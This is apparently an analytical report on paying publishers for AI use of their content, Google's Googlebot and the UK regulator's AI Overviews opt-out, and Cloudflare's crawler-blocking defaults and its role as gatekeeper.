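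The arithmetic is wrong because raising $10 billion at $1 per user would take 10 billion users, and the world has only about 8 billion people. Cloudflare's own 2026 count is 2.5 billion generative AI users, so $1 from each would raise $2.5 billion, a quarter of the revenue Prince hoped to replace. Reddit's $120 million would be almost 5% of that $2.5 billion.

| Who counts as a user | Users | Yearly fee | Pool |
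|---|---|---|---|
| Each person once | 2.5 billion | $1 | $2.5 billion |
| Each person on two services | 5 billion | $1 | $5 billion |
| Each person on four services | 10 billion | $1 | $10 billion |
| Each person once | 2.5 billion | $4 | $10 billion |

Prince may have meant to count people once for every service they use, since each company would pay for its own users. That narrows the gap, but the average user would have to use four services every month to close it. Four seems too many, and Prince expects most people who pay for an AI system to settle on one.

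Raising the fee to $4 per user per year, or 33 cents a month, would work better. It would raise $10 billion, roughly what Prince says OpenAI alone spends on chips in a year. So the industry could probably afford his pool, even though he got the fee wrong. Collecting the money would be harder because, as Prince says, no AI company can afford to pay first.

### Paying for what is new

Prince told Thompson that dividing the pool would be "a whole other can of worms," but in his July 2025 post for Cloudflare he proposes paying creators according to how much they add to what an AI engine already contains. He compares the engine to a block of Swiss cheese and argues that original work that fills one of the holes is worth more than another version of what is already there.

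Prince wants AI companies, not Cloudflare, to score content. "We're not an editor," he told Thompson. Each company would use its own algorithm to judge how reputable and how novel the content is, and OpenAI's ranking would differ from Anthropic's. He thinks a variety of buyers with different tastes would be healthier than one company deciding what matters.

This arrangement gives the buyer an incentive to find that a publisher's work isn't very original. Competition would limit the abuse if publishers could withhold their work from a company that paid too little, but that again requires effective blocking. Novelty is also short-lived. Suppose a reporter reveals that a mayor has taken bribes. Within an hour other sites have rewritten the story, and an AI company can get the information from any of them. To reward the reporter, the company would have to be willing to identify who published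 first and account for that in its ranking.

Prince, who owns a local newspaper and so has some interest in being right, predicts that "local, unique, differentiated content" will be the most valuable. Reddit's deals support his prediction about unique content but are little evidence about local news, where the difficulty is demand. A report on a town council meeting may contain information available nowhere else, but only a few hundred people will ever ask about it. At two cents a use, 300 uses earn $6, which doesn't cover a reporter's time at the meeting. Ceramic's version of pay per use pays more for content that appears in results more often. For Prince's prediction to hold, AI companies would have to pay a much higher price for rare material, and he has not shown that any will.

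He also expects AI companies to become more like Netflix or YouTube, competing on original content. That would raise the price of exclusive work. But people who use one system would miss whatever its rivals had bought, which is part of what he dislikes about a future in which AI companies employ the creators.

### What AI companies have paid so far

Most of the known payments come from direct deals, such as the 50-plus agreements that Weiss and colleagues list and the deals behind Reddit's $120 million. Cloudflare and others are trying to build systems that smaller sellers can join. Microsoft has a marketplace and Google is testing payments, according to Southern's *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (2026).

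No payout figures for pay per crawl, the Gateway or pay per use seem to be public. Ceramic.ai and You.com, the buyers in the July trials, are tiny compared with OpenAI or Google, so even generous terms from them would bring little money to websites as a whole.

In November 2026, Prince said that OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed, as Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. Conroy had announced a research programme on such signals in July. With these hints, OpenAI doesn't have to fetch unchanged pages again and sites don't have to serve them again. A major AI company is therefore paying for more efficient crawling, but this doesn't show that it would pay a publisher each time ChatGPT uses an article.

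Cloudflare itself says licensing is "unlikely to fully replace" the revenue publishers have lost. Small sites have the most reason to worry, since they have lost the largest share of their search traffic and can't negotiate with OpenAI on their own. Prince expects "the vast majority" of the market to consist of direct deals between large publishers and large AI companies. When Thompson objected that this was bad for everybody else, Prince said Cloudflare could act for small publishers, and for small AI companies that want to buy content.

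Cloudflare solves the problem of access by acting for site owners. Anna Patterson, Ceramic's chief executive, says that millions of them will be able to opt in to her company's payments through Cloudflare. But they still need someone to use their work. A small site that loses 10,000 visits a month loses roughly $100 to $300 in advertising revenue. To recover $100 at one cent a use, it would need 10,000 paid uses a month, and most of the AI companies with enough users to supply them have not joined.

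## Google's crawler, the regulators and Cloudflare's power over access

The payment schemes need large buyers, but Google already gets the pages it needs for free. Its crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for the search index, and Google also uses them to generate AI Overviews and AI Mode answers. A site that blocked Googlebot to stay out of those answers would also disappear from ordinary search results. Cloudflare argues that publishers "cannot afford to disallow or block Googlebot." Prince considers this mixed-use crawler (one that gathers pages for several purposes) the main obstacle to a market for content, because OpenAI has little reason to pay for pages that its biggest rival gets for free.

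In December 2025, Prince said that Google sees 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI, 4.6 times as many as Microsoft and 4.8 times as many as Anthropic or Meta, according to *Cloudflare* (2025), a news item about his appearance at a WIRED event. These are Cloudflare's own counts, and the company may have caused some of the gap, because it had spent the previous five months blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites while letting Googlebot in. It said it had stopped 416 billion AI bot requests.

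### What sites could already refuse

Prince told the same audience that a site can't refuse AI training without also leaving Google Search. That was true of AI Overviews at the time, but not of most training. Since 2023, site owners have been able to name Google-Extended in robots.txt, the text file that states their wishes about crawlers. PPC Land (2026) explains that Google-Extended is not a crawler. Googlebot still fetches the page, but the entry tells Google not to train future Gemini models on it or use it for grounding (looking up pages to write or check an answer) in the Gemini app or in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. The entry doesn't affect the site's place in search results.

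Google-Extended doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, which Google treats as part of Search. A site could keep its text out of both by forbidding Google to show extracts from its pages, but its ordinary search results would then lose their descriptions too. The software developer Simon Willison calls Google's use of one crawler "deeply unfair" because it ties training to search and disadvantages other companies that train models. His complaint, like Prince's, applies much more strongly to AI answers than to training.

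### The opt-out prediction

In July 2025, Prince promised to get Google to provide ways to block its AI features. Belanger (2025) doubted this promise in *Cloudflare wants Google to change its AI search crawling. Google likely won't*. That September, Prince predicted that within 12 months Google would let publishers opt out of AI Overviews, either voluntarily or because a regulator forced it to.

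He was right, and the pressure came from Britain. The country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had been investigating Google Search since January 2025, and that autumn it gave Google a legal status that lets the regulator impose rules on the company. On 28 January 2026 the CMA opened a consultation on a rule for publishers, and Google announced the same day that it was exploring an opt-out. In February a Google executive called the opt-out a "huge engineering project." On 3 June the CMA issued its order, and Google launched a control for some British site owners in Search Console, its free service for people who run websites.

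By 31 August, Google was extending the control worldwide, and Schwartz (2026) wrote that day in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that everyone should have it soon. The prediction therefore came true within its 12 months, even if some sites were still waiting. Both routes Prince had allowed for played a part. The British order covers only answers shown to people in the United Kingdom, so it didn't require Google to offer the control elsewhere.

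Prince's prediction was less bold than Belanger's title makes it sound, because the British investigation was well under way when he made it. Still, nobody could be sure that the regulator would order an opt-out or that Google would extend it beyond Britain.

### Why publishers may hesitate to use it

The control is a single switch for a whole site. An owner who turns it off keeps the site's pages out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google says this won't affect the site's ordinary ranking.

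Besides the switch, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to attribute publishers' content clearly and explain how it uses that content. According to the CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*, publishers must be able to refuse the use of their content for training and grounding, both inside and outside search, and Google may not punish them for refusing. These duties took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide controls for individual pages.

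Publishers need to know how many visitors AI answers send them before they can judge whether to opt out. The reports Google launched in June show impressions (how often a site's pages appeared in AI answers) but not clicks. A site that appears 100,000 times a month would lose 1,000 monthly visits by opting out if readers click 1% of the time, but only 100 if they click 0.1% of the time. The June reports would look the same in both cases. The order requires Google to provide click figures for AI answers separately from those for ordinary results, but lets it combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google's first compliance report is due by 3 January 2027.

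Even good click figures wouldn't measure what a site gains by opting out. Agarwal and Sen's experiment produced extra clicks by hiding the whole overview, but a publisher that opts out removes only its own pages, and Google can usually write the overview from other sites' pages. The publisher then loses its link in the overview and still competes with the summary for attention. Opting out, like blocking, works well only if enough sites take part.

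Controls for individual pages should make the decision easier, because a publisher could withdraw a random half of its articles and compare the total visits each half gets from Google. With only a site-wide switch, it has to compare one month with another, and a change in the news or in Google's ranking could easily hide the effect of withdrawing.

Neither Google nor the CMA seems to have published how many sites have opted out of AI answers. The nearest figures are in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026), which reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare refuse AI training and under 1% refuse search crawlers. Opting out of AI answers puts more visibility at risk than refusing training does, so the share opting out may well be below 17%.

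Cloudflare wanted the CMA to make Google split Googlebot into separate crawlers instead of relying on a switch run by Google. A site could then block the AI crawler itself. Under the present arrangement, Googlebot still takes the page and the owner has to trust Google to respect the site's choice, with the CMA checking. Cloudflare also has a commercial reason to prefer separate crawlers, since it can block or charge a crawler but has no role in Google's switch.

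### Cloudflare's threat to block Googlebot

Four weeks after the British order, Cloudflare tried to force the separation itself. In *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare blog post dated 1 July 2026, Lee and Becker sorted AI crawling into three uses. Search means building an index to answer later questions. Agent means software acting for a person at that moment, such as ChatGPT fetching a page its user asked about. Training means collecting material to build or adjust a model.

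From 15 September, new sites would block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements but admit search crawlers. Lee and Becker reasoned that owners who put advertisements on a page mean it to be seen by people. A crawler with more than one use would be subject to the strictest rule for any of them. Cloudflare classes Googlebot as both a search and a training crawler, so Googlebot would lose access wherever the owner had blocked training, as would Apple's and Microsoft's search crawlers.

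Accounts differ on who the new defaults would cover. SEO Sherpa's *Cloudflare Adds New Ways to Identify and Manage AI Crawlers* includes existing free users who had never changed their settings. Cloudflare's official notice, *New options to manage AI traffic*, applies the defaults only to new domains, which would include new sites added by existing customers. The confusion probably arose because the rule on mixed-use crawlers did affect existing customers. Southern (2026) warned in *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* that sites that had blocked training could end up blocking Googlebot. Lee and Becker confirmed that this included anyone using the older "Block AI bots" setting.

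Cloudflare backed down before the deadline. On 21 August, Lee announced in *Say it once* that new customers would start with no blocks unless they said they earned money from advertising on their site. For those who said so, Cloudflare would disallow training but keep the site in search. Lee doesn't mention blocking agents by default for either group, so Cloudflare appears to have dropped that too.

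Mixed-use crawlers could keep their access to sites that refused training if their owners met four conditions:

- They respect a request in robots.txt not to train on a site.
- They let sites opt out of AI summaries.
- They show owners which pages were available for training and how their content performed in search.
- They show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results.

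Google could meet much of this with what it was already building for the CMA. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented the result as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose crawlers it labelled "Accountable." Site owners now have four settings for training:

| Setting | Crawlers used only for training | Googlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Cloudflare admits them | Cloudflare admits it |
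| Disallow AI Training | Cloudflare blocks them | Cloudflare admits it for search and asks Google not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Cloudflare blocks them on those pages | Cloudflare blocks it on those pages |
| Block | Cloudflare blocks them everywhere | Cloudflare blocks it everywhere |

Googlebot therefore kept its access after 15 September except on sites whose owners chose one of the two blocking settings. Rijo reports that Cloudflare turned existing blocks on training into requests in robots.txt. In August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) had relayed a claim that the older setting was already blocking Googlebot. The claim was a single anecdote, and Cloudflare says its blocks did not apply to mixed-use crawlers until September.

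The 17% and 1% figures explain why Cloudflare retreated. Most sites that refuse training still want search visitors, so Cloudflare would have punished its own customers to put pressure on Google. The compromise is also uneven. Cloudflare blocks training crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon on its network, but it lets Googlebot take the page and trusts Google to respect a robots.txt request not to train on it. Those four companies were easier to block because they had done what Cloudflare asked and used separate crawlers for training. Microsoft received the Accountable label even though Bing doesn't yet support the robots.txt request (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*). Microsoft is aiming to support it by early 2027.

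### Lawsuits and Google's own payments

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, took the complaint about Googlebot to court in Washington in September 2025. It argues that Google uses its search monopoly to make publishers supply material for AI Overviews as a condition of appearing in search. The education company Chegg had sued on similar grounds that February. Google rejects the claims and says AI Overviews help people discover more sites.

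Google's new switch weakens the argument that publishers now have no choice, but it does not resolve claims about the two years when AI Overviews were a standard part of American search and publishers had no such switch. Penske must also show how much of any loss came from the overviews, which is difficult given the evidence on publishers' traffic.

The European Union may go further than Britain has. Independent publishers complained to the European Commission in June 2025, and on 9 December it opened an investigation into whether Google had used publishers' work without paying them properly or giving them a workable way to refuse. In April 2026, Australia proposed charging large platforms 2.25% of their Australian revenue if they don't make deals with news publishers. The British order requires no payment, though the CMA says it may consider further measures to secure a fair exchange.

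Google has started paying some publishers. In December 2025, it announced a pilot with *Der Spiegel*, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and others to try AI features on their Google News pages. This shows that Google will pay for cooperation when it wants a particular product. The pilot differs from the market Prince has in mind because Google chooses who takes part. The opt-out could give publishers more bargaining power, but only if Google can't easily replace their work with another site's.

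### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Some people who share Prince's concern about Google's power also worry about Cloudflare's. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* objects that one-click blocking makes Cloudflare "a central arbiter of what information flows on the internet" and calls for open, community-driven solutions instead. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, has criticised Cloudflare over its control of AI agents. People may read a page in any browser, so it seems odd that software they send should need a network company's approval.

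Lee and Becker openly acknowledge this power, calling the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth." Cloudflare decides whether a bot counts as search, agent or training, and whether it qualifies as "Verified," which a bot now needs to avoid a default block. Cloudflare also has paying customers on both sides, and its own platform runs automated programs for thousands of developers.

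Prince replies that customers can leave Cloudflare in 30 seconds. This is a fair answer to a site owner who dislikes the rules, and the retreat over Googlebot suggests that Cloudflare does worry about losing customers. But a start-up whose agent Cloudflare has put in the wrong category can't leave, because the sites it wants to visit chose Cloudflare.

Prince also replies that Cloudflare should not judge content, which is why he wants AI companies to decide what an article is worth. That addresses the fear that Cloudflare will favour some opinions over others, but the critics are mostly concerned about access. Cloudflare can decide which companies' software gets to read articles even if it stays neutral about their content.

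The best defence of Cloudflare is that site owners make the final choice and need someone to enforce it. A robots.txt file is only a request, and some crawlers ignore it. An open standard would still need a company to identify crawlers and block them. The danger is more that one company writes the categories, sets the defaults and sells the enforcement, particularly since many owners never change a default.

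Cloudflare has since given site owners finer control over agents. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published on 4 November, introduced tools for managing personal agents, and its *Changelog* explains that owners can now set a separate rule for each of the most popular ones. A shop can admit an assistant that brings it buyers without admitting every other agent. This helps well-known agents most, since newcomers outside that group have no settings of their own.

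Outside support for Cloudflare's standards could limit its control over them. Montti (2026) reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and browser makers support PACT, a Cloudflare protocol for deciding which agents to trust. But large companies can meet the requirements of such protocols more easily than small ones. Lee and Becker admit that their proposals for passing trust between companies may not work for people who would be at risk if they were identifiable, and suggest that the web will also need methods that protect privacy.
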